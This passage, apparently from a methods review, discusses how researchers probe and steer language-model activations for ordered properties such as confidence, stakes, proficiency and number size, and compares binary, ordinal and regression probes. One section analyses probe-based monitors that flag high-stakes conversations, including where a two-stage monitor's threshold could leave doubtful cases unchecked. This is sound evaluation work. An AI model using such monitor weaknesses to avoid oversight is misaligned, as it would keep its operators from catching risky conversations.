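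The steering tests on Gemma also left out the middle of the range. Half of the test questions came from the top three classes and half from the bottom three, so the tests included no answers rated between 30% and 70%. The middle might behave differently. Kumaran and colleagues warn that averaging high- and low-confidence activations does not produce a medium-confidence activation, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". The average would represent medium confidence if activations followed a straight path as confidence rose. The researchers offer the warning as an analogy, and comparing the average with the mean activation of the middle classes would test it.

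### Groups from one side of a decision

The abstention study gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option, to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. They ranked these by

m = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

and took 75 questions from each end. From each 75 they chose 25, so that no answer position made up more than 28% of a group. Without this step, the vector might have encoded a preference for, say, option 2.

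In the high group, the average probability was 64% for the answer and 12% for abstaining. In the low group, the averages were 29% and 27%, so the model was almost equally likely to give the answer or abstain. The answer's average could not fall below the average for abstaining, because the selection excluded every question on which the model abstained.

The vector still worked well beyond that point. On 500 other questions, the strongest steering towards low confidence produced 66.5% abstention, and the strongest steering towards high confidence produced 7.0%. In the driving model, by contrast, a vector from moderate and high speeds barely controlled speed. Confidence may follow a straighter path than speed, but the methods also differed. Kumaran and colleagues used a difference in means, while Taş and Wagner used principal component analysis, which can switch abruptly to an unrelated property.

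Ranking by margin also mixes confidence in the answer with confidence in abstaining. From the low group to the high group, the first rose by 35 points and the second fell by 15, so part of the vector may represent the option to abstain rather than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, but their analysis also combines the two changes into one number, so it cannot separate them. Ranking the questions by each probability separately would give two vectors to compare.

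### When the model applies a cut-off

Kumaran asked whether a model's stated confidence reflects the truth of its answer or its readiness to stand by that answer. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations from right after the answer predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the instruction about abstaining. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran did not have to choose a cut-off for either probe, because abstention and correctness are already yes-or-no outcomes.

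However, the model's own choice of whether to abstain may involve a cut-off. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran points out that a cut-off alone could produce this gap. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness.

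To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the model's output probabilities could explain. In models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to commitment. But random error in a model's confidence could give the same pattern, because it can push confidence below the cut-off and make the model abstain, yet is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The analysis does show that stated confidence and the later choice share something other than correctness, which may be a readiness to commit or just noise.

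Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's activations formed two clusters along the probe's direction for abstention. The clusters were 3.06 standard deviations apart, and their sizes closely matched the shares of questions on which the model later answered and abstained. A real gap between clusters would make the exact cut-off unimportant, as it did for floating bodies. But the clusters may be less distinct than they look, because the probe's AUROC of 0.94 on held-out questions implies a separation of about 2.2 standard deviations if the clusters are bell curves of equal width. The 3.06 figure might be higher because the projection included the probe's own training cases.

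For steering, Kumaran built one vector from the 100 highest and 100 lowest cases by stated confidence, and another from the 100 highest and 100 lowest by output probability. In Gemma 4, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that mattered most for abstention. Kumaran could still increase abstention with the stated-confidence vector after removing the part that lay along the other vector. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a similarity of about 0.80, too high to separate their effects clearly. The choice of confidence measure for ranking cases can therefore matter much more in one model than in another.

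### Confidence as a number

Miao and Ungar had a model attempt each question 50 times and used the share of correct attempts as its accuracy on that question. They trained ridge regression probes, which predict a number using a weighted sum and penalize large weights, to predict either the binned accuracy or whether an answer was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best test R² was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for the model's stated confidence.

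Labelling single attempts as right or wrong loses information differently from applying a cut-off. If a model gets one question right 60% of the time and another 95% of the time, a cut-off at 50% always labels both "high". When each attempt is labelled separately, the first question is labelled "right" 60% of the time and the second 95%, so a probe with enough data can still learn the difference.

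To build steering vectors, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 different instructions about how confident to be. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences across questions. Both groups contain the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. But high ratings mostly come from instructions to sound confident, so the vector may partly encode the instruction, and stricter cut-offs could strengthen this effect.

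Elsewhere, Miao and Ungar describe the groups as the top and bottom quartiles. These match cut-offs of 75% and 25% only if a quarter of the ratings fall above 75% and a quarter fall below 25%. They do not compare the two definitions. Since they rescaled the vector to a fixed length, the choice of definition could change only its direction.

Raising the steering strength from −0.75 to +0.75 increased average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99% in Mistral-7B, from 18% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 29% to 93% in Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar then used the probe's accuracy estimate to set a separate strength for each question, which a high-or-low label could not have done as precisely. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 35.1 to 3.3 points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

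Confidence and correctness seem to have separate directions even when no researcher has chosen a cut-off. In Miao and Ungar's regression probes, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence had a cosine similarity below 0.04. Kumaran's probes for correctness and abstention had a similarity of −0.01. Binning is therefore unlikely to explain the apparent separation, although noise in either probe's direction would also pull the similarity towards zero.

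The separation depends on how researchers measure it. When Miao and Ungar compared differences in means instead, the similarity between confidence and accuracy was +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it also solved the problem, so the prompt clearly matters. The method may matter too, since a difference in means and a probe's weights generally point in different directions, even on a straight path.

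### Stakes on a ten-point scale

Stakes are harder to define than confidence, because no later answer or decision can confirm a stakes rating. To train their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o generate high- and low-stakes situations and write messages to fit them. GPT-4o then rated the messages, and the researchers used these ratings to filter them. They also removed messages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

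For evaluation, McKenzie and colleagues took existing conversations, including medical notes and requests to use software tools, and labelled them using GPT-4o's ratings. A rating of 1 to 3 meant low stakes and 8 to 10 meant high stakes. They dropped the middling and doubtful cases, then balanced each dataset so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. They also labelled some conversations by hand and largely agreed with GPT-4o. If the middling and doubtful cases had already been dropped from those conversations, this agreement supports the labels only for clear cases.

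Dropping the middle raises AUROC, but it also affects how often a monitor would raise an alarm. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The 1% is a share of only the conversations that GPT-4o labelled clearly low-stakes.

A rough calculation shows how the probe might treat the conversations that the filter removed. Suppose that stakes are normally distributed, that the filter removes the middle third, and that the probe's output has a correlation of 0.74 with stakes. This probe would also detect about 43% of the high third while flagging 1% of the low third. At the same threshold, it would flag about 9% of the middle third. Most of the conversations it flagged outside the high third would therefore come from the middle third, which the evaluation left out. Whether those flags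 are mistakes depends on where the operator sets the cut-off for high stakes.

Borderline cases also affect the two-stage monitor that McKenzie and colleagues propose. A probe first scores every conversation, using about a millionth of the compute that a language-model monitor needs. A larger model then checks the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. In the same example, if the larger model checked the 20% of conversations nearest the median, almost half of them would have middling stakes. The published tests do not show how well the larger model would handle these middling cases.

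The median is a cut-off that depends on the sample. In the balanced test sets, it falls roughly between the high and low groups. If only 5% of conversations in real use were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary low-stakes ones. The larger model would then recheck those, while more doubtful conversations with higher scores went unchecked. An operator could avoid this by rechecking a fixed range of scores, chosen using data with a realistic share of high-stakes conversations.

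GPT-4o has already rated the conversations that the filter removed. Plotting the probe's average output for each rating from 1 to 10 would show whether the output rises steadily through the middle ratings or jumps at some point, and which cut-off would best separate the conversations.

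## Should ordered levels be treated as unrelated classes?

Stakes rated from 1 to 10 and confidence given in ten classes already have ordered levels, so a researcher can train a probe on all the levels instead of choosing a single cut-off between "high" and "low". But training a probe still requires an assumption about how the levels are related, and three common types of probe differ in that assumption.

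### Three probes for the same levels

Suppose there are K levels, and an activation h has d entries. A categorical probe learns a separate direction wₖ and offset bₖ for each level, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y = k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

This formula does not use the order of the levels, so the probe would fit equally well if a researcher swapped the names of levels 2 and 5.

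An ordinal probe often uses the proportional-odds model, which has a single direction w and K − 1 cut-offs θₖ in rising order:

P(y ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − w · h)

The probability of one level is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities, so P(y = 3) = σ(θ₃ − w · h) − σ(θ₂ − w · h). Raising w · h by 1 multiplies the odds of being above each cut-off by the same factor, which is why this is called the proportional odds model.

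The third option is linear regression on the level numbers, which predicts w · h + b and rounds it to the nearest level. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) shows that rounding is the same as fixing the cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5 and so on. This assumes that the levels are equally spaced. *SIGMA* (2026) estimates the severity of depression from interviews. It avoids this assumption for symptoms scored from 0 to 3 by learning the cut-offs from the data.

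| Probe | What it learns | Number of parameters | With 5 levels and 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical (softmax) | A direction and an offset for each level | K(d + 1) | 20,485 |
| Ordinal (proportional odds) | One direction and K − 1 cut-offs | d + K − 1 | 4,100 |
| Linear regression | One direction and one offset | d + 1 | 4,097 |

The ordinal probe has only three more parameters than the regression, while the categorical probe has about five times as many as either. The categorical probe is therefore more likely to overfit when there are few examples.

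### Five levels with uneven spacing

Suppose a label has five levels with these typical speeds: walking at 5 km/h, running at 10, cycling at 20, city driving at 45 and motorway driving at 120. Suppose also that each level has the same number of cases and that a model represents speed itself along one direction. The least-squares line that predicts level number (1 to 5) from speed is 3 + 0.0296 × (speed − 40).

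| Level | Speed (km/h) | Regression output | Rounded | Range an ordinal probe could learn (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Walking | 5 | 1.96 | 2 | below 7.5 |
| 2 Running | 10 | 2.11 | 2 | 7.5 to 15 |
| 3 Cycling | 20 | 2.41 | 2 | 15 to 32.5 |
| 4 City driving | 45 | 3.15 | 3 | 32.5 to 82.5 |
| 5 Motorway driving | 120 | 5.37 | 5 | above 82.5 |

The rounded regression gets only two of the five levels right, but its unrounded output puts all five in the correct order, so only the fixed cut-offs are wrong. Under the conditions of Li and Duan's theorem, regression on the level numbers and an ordinal probe should find the same direction. A researcher could keep the regression's direction and learn four cut-offs along it.

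If the model represented the logarithm of speed instead, the levels would be almost evenly spaced and the rounded regression would get all five right. So whether the levels are evenly spaced depends on the representation as well as the labels.

The gaps between an ordinal probe's cut-offs give an estimate of the spacing between levels, which regression on level numbers cannot provide. But these gaps are relative to the noise, so a wide gap can mean either that the levels are far apart or that the labels are unusually reliable. A categorical probe could also classify all five levels correctly, but a researcher would have to compare its five directions to find out whether the levels lie in order along a line.

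### Does one direction serve every boundary?

The proportional-odds model uses the same w at every boundary between levels. This may be wrong. For example, spelling might separate beginners' essays from intermediate ones, while idiom separates intermediate essays from advanced ones.

Pedregosa and colleagues describe a loss for ordinal probes that makes the assumption easy to see. For one case it is

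Σ log(1 + exp(−sₖ(θₖ − w · h)))

summed over the K − 1 boundaries, where sₖ is 1 if the case is at level k or below and −1 if it is above. Each term is the loss of an ordinary logistic probe for one boundary, so the ordinal probe amounts to K − 1 binary probes that must share a direction. Fitting the proportional-odds model by maximum likelihood uses a different loss, but if the model is correct, both lead to the same direction and cut-offs as the data grow.

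A researcher can test the assumption by removing the constraint and training a separate binary probe for each k, with cases above level k labeled 1 and the rest labeled 0. The researcher then compares the probes' directions w₁, w₂ and so on.

Cosine similarities between these directions need to be compared with both the level expected by chance and the highest level the data allow. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of only about 0.016 (*Have I Seen Enough?*, 2026), so a similarity of 0.3 would be far above chance even though the directions would be 73° apart. The highest level the data allow is usually below 1. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a difference in means and a probe's weights had an average similarity of only 0.85, even though both came from the same labels.

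Splitting the data in half gives a better estimate of this upper limit. Suppose two probes for the lowest boundary, each trained on a different half, have a similarity of 0.60, and two probes for the highest boundary, trained the same way, have a similarity of 0.50. If the errors are independent, noise alone would limit the similarity between probes for the two boundaries to about √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.55. An observed similarity of 0.45, also from separate halves, would then imply a similarity of about 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 without noise.

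Probes trained on every case can miss a bend like the one in the curved path described earlier. If there are enough cases, it is worth also training probes on only two adjacent levels, k and k + 1.

Directions can differ without much practical effect. *Have I Seen Enough?* reports that a probe transferred between two attributes although their directions had a similarity of only 0.266. A researcher should also check how much AUROC falls at each boundary when the shared direction is used instead of that boundary's own. If AUROC hardly falls, the ordinal probe loses little by using one direction for every boundary.

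### Measuring errors on an ordered scale

Accuracy ignores how far off a prediction is, but three other measures take the order into account:

- Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between the prediction and the truth. It also equals the average number of boundaries that the prediction puts on the wrong side of a case.
- Rank correlation (Spearman's version) replaces the predictions and the true levels with their ranks, gives tied cases their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation.
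- Weighted kappa compares the errors with those expected by chance. With the usual squared weights it is 1 − D/E, where D is the sum of squared errors and E is the sum expected if the same predictions were shuffled among the cases. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

The table applies these measures to three sets of predictions for one case at each level from 1 to 5.

| Predictions for levels 1 to 5 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
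|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 (the rounded regression) | 40% | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 (one level too high where possible) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5, 2, 3, 4, 1 (highest and lowest swapped) | 60% | 1.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The third set has the highest accuracy but is the worst on every other measure. The second set has the best rank correlation, even though four of its five predictions are wrong, because a constant shift has little effect on rank correlation.

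Rank correlation can also hide levels that have merged. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a language model turned ten intensity words into numbers. The rank correlation with the expected order was 0.845, even though "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 0.50. Weighted kappa with squared weights counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one, which again assumes equal spacing.

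### Language proficiency within and across corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) make the most direct comparison of these probes in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They used 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text had a level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). Because few texts were at C2, they merged C1 and C2, leaving five levels.

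They trained probes on every fifth layer of seven embedding models. They used linear regression, an ordinal probe, a categorical logistic probe and two small neural networks, one to predict the level number and one to choose a class. They tested the probes first on held-out texts from the same mix of corpora, then on a corpus left out of training. The table shows weighted kappa at the best layer for the three Qwen3 models, which share an architecture.

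| Probe | Within corpora: 0.6B | 4B | 8B | New corpus: 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.677 | 0.451 | 0.404 | 0.377 |
| Ordinal | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.450 | 0.426 | 0.458 |
| Logistic (categorical) | 0.660 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.407 | 0.497 | 0.447 |
| Neural regression | 0.698 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.435 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Neural classifier | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.391 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

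Within corpora, the choice between the three linear probes made little difference to kappa. The logistic probe, which ignores the order of the levels, scored 0.017 lower than the ordinal probe in the smallest model but 0.036 higher in the largest. Learning the cut-offs instead of assuming equal spacing raised kappa by at most 0.024.

The logistic probe had a much clearer advantage on macro-F1, which averages a score for each level and ignores how far off the errors are. Across the three models, it averaged 0.56 within corpora, compared with 0.47 for the ordinal probe and 0.46 for linear regression. The probes differed little on kappa, so how strongly the results favour the logistic probe depends on which metric is reported.

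Every probe did much worse on new corpora. A baseline that used only text, sentence and word lengths fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of the corpora, such as topic and language, rather than a general representation of proficiency.

Differences in cut-offs may explain part of the drop. The corpora assigned levels in different ways: two averaged three raters' judgements, one converted comparisons between pairs of essays into levels, and one used the level of the learner's course. A B1 text in one corpus could therefore be B2 in another. If only the cut-offs differed, a probe would still rank the new texts well, and refitting its four cut-offs on a few of them would restore much of its kappa. Rank correlations within each new corpus would show how well the probe ranks the texts.

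Kappa also depends on the range of levels in the test set. In the Italian corpus, 96% of texts are at A2 or B1, so even random predictions with the same frequencies would rarely be far off. The same typical error therefore gives a lower kappa there than in a test set that covers all five levels.

### Summary quality and misplaced cut-offs

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a case where moving the cut-offs greatly improved the results. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They trained ordinal probes, using the boundary-by-boundary loss described above, to predict the median rating of three experts from a few dozen sparse autoencoder features.

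They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Its ordinal version bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings lie between them, so it doesn't assume the levels are equally spaced.

| Criterion | Gemma's own rating | Probe on Gemma | Qwen's own rating | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
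| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes agreed with the experts better than the models' own ratings did in seven of the eight comparisons, although both differences for relevance were within the margin of error. The gap was widest for fluency, where experts gave 86% of summaries a 5 and both models usually rated them lower. Gemma's ratings matched the experts' on only 13% of summaries, and Qwen's on 25%.

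However, the models still ranked the summaries in roughly the right direction. Their Kendall rank correlation with the experts, which counts pairs in the right order, was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. Haldar and colleagues then mapped each model's average rating to the experts' scale, allowing the mapping to stretch or merge levels but never reverse their order. This alone raised α for fluency to 0.286 for Gemma and 0.293 for Qwen, which is 72% and 57% of the way to the probes' scores. Most of the apparent gain from reading the activations therefore came from learning where the experts' cut-offs lay. The activations also seem to contain more information than the judge's ratings, because the probes still beat an ordinal model fitted to all five of the judge's output probabilities by 0.178 and 0.208.

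Haldar and colleagues also used a high-or-low cut-off to choose features before training the ordinal probe. They compared summaries rated 4 or 5 with those rated 1 to 3, which put only 120 of the 1,280 training summaries in the low group for fluency. The cut-off probably does not explain the results, since probes on the full activations, which needed no feature selection, scored within 0.03 of the probes on selected features in seven of eight cases. They did not train categorical or regression probes, so their results cannot show whether using the order of the ratings helped.

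### Ordered labels in models that read images

In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed three models that accept images and text. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the level number, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels. When the prompt explained the scale and the answer format, the best layers reached correlations of 0.756 to 0.938. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers selected the probe by its score on the test data for three of the four data sets.

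The tasks are hard to compare because ties lower the highest possible rank correlation. If a probe's output has no ties and orders every case correctly, the correlation is √(1 − Σpₖ³), where pₖ is the share of cases at level k.

| Task | Levels | Rank correlation across the three models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from a face | 8 | 0.924 to 0.938 | 0.98 |
| Aesthetic quality of a photograph | 5 | 0.906 to 0.919 | 0.98 |
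| Decade of a photograph | 5 | 0.773 to 0.843 | 0.98 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 0.756 to 0.758 | 0.77 |

Eye disease has the lowest scores, but they are the closest to their maximum. However, because 73% of the images show healthy eyes, a probe that separated healthy from diseased eyes perfectly but ranked the diseased ones at random would already score 0.755. The reported correlations are therefore almost no evidence of whether the models represent the order of the four disease grades. Computing the rank correlation among diseased eyes alone would be a better test.

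Accuracy doesn't settle the question either. In the same study, linear classifiers reached 84 to 91% accuracy on these images, but a classifier that only separated healthy from diseased eyes and labeled every diseased eye "moderate" would reach 89%.

### When a categorical probe is the better choice

Ordered levels can also differ in kind. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that activations for numbers jump where the number of digits changes, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. In all six models tested, the jump at 100 was at least 3.9 times as large as the one at 10. A probe with a direction for each group can use any feature that distinguishes two-digit from three-digit numbers, even one unrelated to size. The same could be true of the speed levels above, since walking, cycling and driving differ in more than speed.

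A categorical probe also suits levels that form separate clusters instead of lying along a line. An ordinal probe may work on such clusters too, so a high score from one doesn't prove that the model represents the levels in order. For example, if three tight clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, there is a direction that puts them in any order you choose. The same is true of five clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, unless their centres happen to lie in a space of three dimensions or fewer.

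To check whether the order of the levels matters, a researcher can rename levels 1 to 5 as, say, 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, retrain the ordinal probe and compare its score on new data with the original probe's. The score should fall sharply if the levels lie close to a line, but hardly change if they form equally distant clusters, which a categorical probe would describe better.

Some neighbouring levels may not be distinct enough to keep separate. *Rating the Raters* (2026) analysed language models' ratings of text using a model from educational testing that does not force the cut-offs into order. On some scales the cut-offs came out in the wrong order, even though the raters agreed well with each other on most scales. The insult and status scales each had one such reversal, which merging one or two neighbouring levels would probably fix. A proportional-odds probe can't reveal this problem because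 its cut-offs are always in order.

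## What does a regression probe add, and where does it fail?

A regression probe doesn't need levels or cut-offs, but a researcher must still choose a scale, a range of cases and a penalty on large weights, and each choice can change the result.

### The ridge probe

The usual regression probe is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

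Here yᵢ is the measured quantity for case i, such as a speed in km/h, hᵢ is its activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike logistic regression, this problem has an exact solution. Subtract the mean from y and from every entry of the activations, and stack the N activations as the rows of a matrix H. Then

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares, which has a single solution only if there are more cases than dimensions.

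The effect of λ is easiest to see along one principal component at a time. There, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars*, the weight is

(covariance with y) / (variance of the activations + λ/N)

Least squares divides each component's covariance with y by its variance alone, so a tiny chance covariance can give a large weight to a component along which activations hardly vary. A large λ prevents this and turns w towards the covariance of h with y. For a 0/1 label, that covariance points along the difference in means, so a ridge probe with a large λ is the nearest equivalent of a difference in means for a continuous quantity.

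Emneby and colleagues predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations. They scaled the years to a variance of 1, so R² is roughly 1 minus the squared error. With least squares, the squared error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on new ones. With ridge regression, it was 0.27 on the training names and 0.28 on new ones. R² on new names was about 0.62 for least squares and 0.72 for ridge. Only the ridge direction had much effect on the model's output.

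### What a two-bin score hides

Suppose four probes predict the speeds of the ten road users, and each makes a different kind of error. With a cut-off at the median, all four have a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Predicted speed | Rank correlation | R² | Plot of predicted against true speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the correct half (15.6 or 47.2 km/h) | 0.87 | 0.67 | Two flat lines |
| 20 km/h too high | 1 | −0.08 | A line parallel to the diagonal |
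| Half the true speed | 1 | 0.08 | A line that rises too slowly |
| In the correct half, but in reverse order within it | 0.52 | −0.28 | Two falling lines |

Rank correlation detects errors in order but not a wrong offset or scale. R² takes every error in km/h into account, so it penalises the second and third probes heavily, even though a researcher could correct either with a single addition or multiplication.

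The first probe has the best R² even though it distinguishes only two speeds. For a normally distributed quantity, knowing only which half a case belongs to gives an R² of 0.64, the square of the 0.80 factor for a median split. An R² of 0.6 can therefore come from a representation with just two levels, but a plot of the predictions would show them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a U-shape in a plot of the errors suggests a curved relationship that the probe misses, while a fan shape suggests that the errors grow with the quantity.

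Plotting a probe's predictions against the true values can reveal errors that barely affect R². In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained ridge probes to predict the logarithm of each number. R² was high in every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the plot showed horizontal bands, because the predictions mostly reflected how many digits a number had. If numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that used only the number of digits would still have an R² of 0.99. By layer 10, the points lay close to the diagonal.

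### From "present or absent" to a measurement

In 2018, a common way to test whether an image classifier used a concept was to train a linear classifier to separate images that contained the concept from random images. This suits concepts that an image can lack, such as stripes, but not the size of cell nuclei, which has some value in every tissue image. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the linear classifier with least-squares regression. Their network classified small images of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients as tumour or normal tissue, with 92% accuracy. For 300 images with outlined nuclei, they measured the nuclei's average area, two aspects of their shape and three of their texture. The regression concept vector for each measure is the direction in which that measure rises fastest.

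Graziani and colleagues scored a concept's relevance by multiplying R² by the average effect of a small step along the concept's vector on the network's output, then dividing by the spread of those effects. Two texture measures were relevant by this score. The two shape measures scored close to zero, and the researchers suspected that these measures' vectors were random directions. The older relevance score, which ignores R² and the size of the effects, had given one shape measure a p-value of 0.01, compared with 1.0 under the new score.

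R² is useful as a warning only if it is computed on images held out of the fit. A layer of such a network has many thousands of activations, so least squares without a penalty could fit 300 images perfectly, whatever measure it was predicting.

*Regression-based Deep-Learning predicts molecular biomarkers from pathology slides* (El Nahhas, Loeffler and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison, using tissue slides from 11,671 patients with nine types of cancer. The study trained predictors instead of probing a frozen model, so its results concern how much useful information binning removes from training labels, not what a network represents.

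For a score of faulty DNA repair, regression did at least as well as classification in all seven cancer types tested within the main data set, but had no significant advantage on patients outside that data set. For five other biomarkers, regression had a higher AUROC in 8 of 34 comparisons and did equally well in the rest. Both methods were tested against binned labels, which if anything favoured the classifiers, because they had trained on such labels.

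Among 2,297 patients with bowel cancer, a high predicted level of immune-cell activity went with a hazard ratio (relative risk of death) of 0.74 for the classifier and 0.03 for regression. The gap looks much larger than it is, because the first figure compares two groups, while the second gives the change in risk per unit of a continuous score, and patients may differ by much less than one unit. El Nahhas and colleagues also split the regression scores at the median, which is a fairer comparison, and report that regression still did better.

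### How large is the number?

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared regression, classification and a model's own answers on the same task. They asked seven open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Ridge probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token. In the best layer of Mistral-7B, R² was above 0.998 and the median error was 2.3%.

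The accuracy of these probes depended heavily on the number format. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary decimals. A probe trained and tested on numbers from scientific papers had an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers have many roles in papers and may be represented in different parts of activation space depending on their role.

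Comparing the two regression predictions was an unreliable way to find the larger of two numbers when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%. A logistic probe on the last token of the question did much better.

| Model | Model's answers | Logistic probe | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58% | 96% | 87% |
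| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% | 95% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% | 96% |

The classifier had two advantages. It needed only the sign of the difference, whereas comparing two predictions combines the errors of both. It also read the activation after the model had processed the whole question and could already have compared the numbers. A regression probe at the same point, trained to predict the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, beat the comparison of separate predictions in every model. In four models the classifier was still clearly better when the numbers were close. The cut-off here is not arbitrary, because the question is whether the ratio is above or below 1.

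The probes were more accurate than the models' answers partly because the probes were trained on 8,000 examples, while the models saw only one example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. Fine-tuning on the same kind of questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' 96%.

### The range of cases and a few large errors

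R² compares a probe's errors with the variation in the test data, so it rises when the data cover a wider range. A probe whose predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.6 would have an R² of 0.99 on numbers of 2 to 10 digits, like those used by Zhu and colleagues, but only 0.39 on numbers of a single length. Dropping the middle of the range also raises R², because the remaining values vary more. A typical error in km/h or per cent is easier to compare between data sets.

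Because R² squares the errors, a few bad predictions can dominate it. This probably happened with scientific papers, where R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%. If the errors followed a bell curve, numbers in papers would typically lie within a factor of about 1.4 of their average. They surely vary much more than that, so a minority of very large errors must be lowering R².

R² also has no lower limit, and a probe can score extremely badly on cases outside its training range. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a robotics study, reports any value below −1 as −1. This keeps one failure from dominating an average, but the average then depends on the floor the researcher chooses.

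### Logarithms, raw values and bounded targets

On a raw scale, an error of 100 counts the same whether the true value is 50 or 5 billion, while a logarithmic scale gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. For numbers of 2 to 10 digits, the ten-digit ones would account for about 90% of the variance on the raw scale, so R² would depend little on how well the probe predicts the others. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a researcher who uses a logarithmic scale for car speeds must drop the stationary cars or add a constant to every speed, and the size of the constant affects how far zero lies from the other values.

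A good fit on one scale doesn't show that the model uses that scale. On the earlier example curve, where activations have entries t and t², linear probes for t and for t² would both have an R² of 1. Distances between activations are more informative. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured them for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%.

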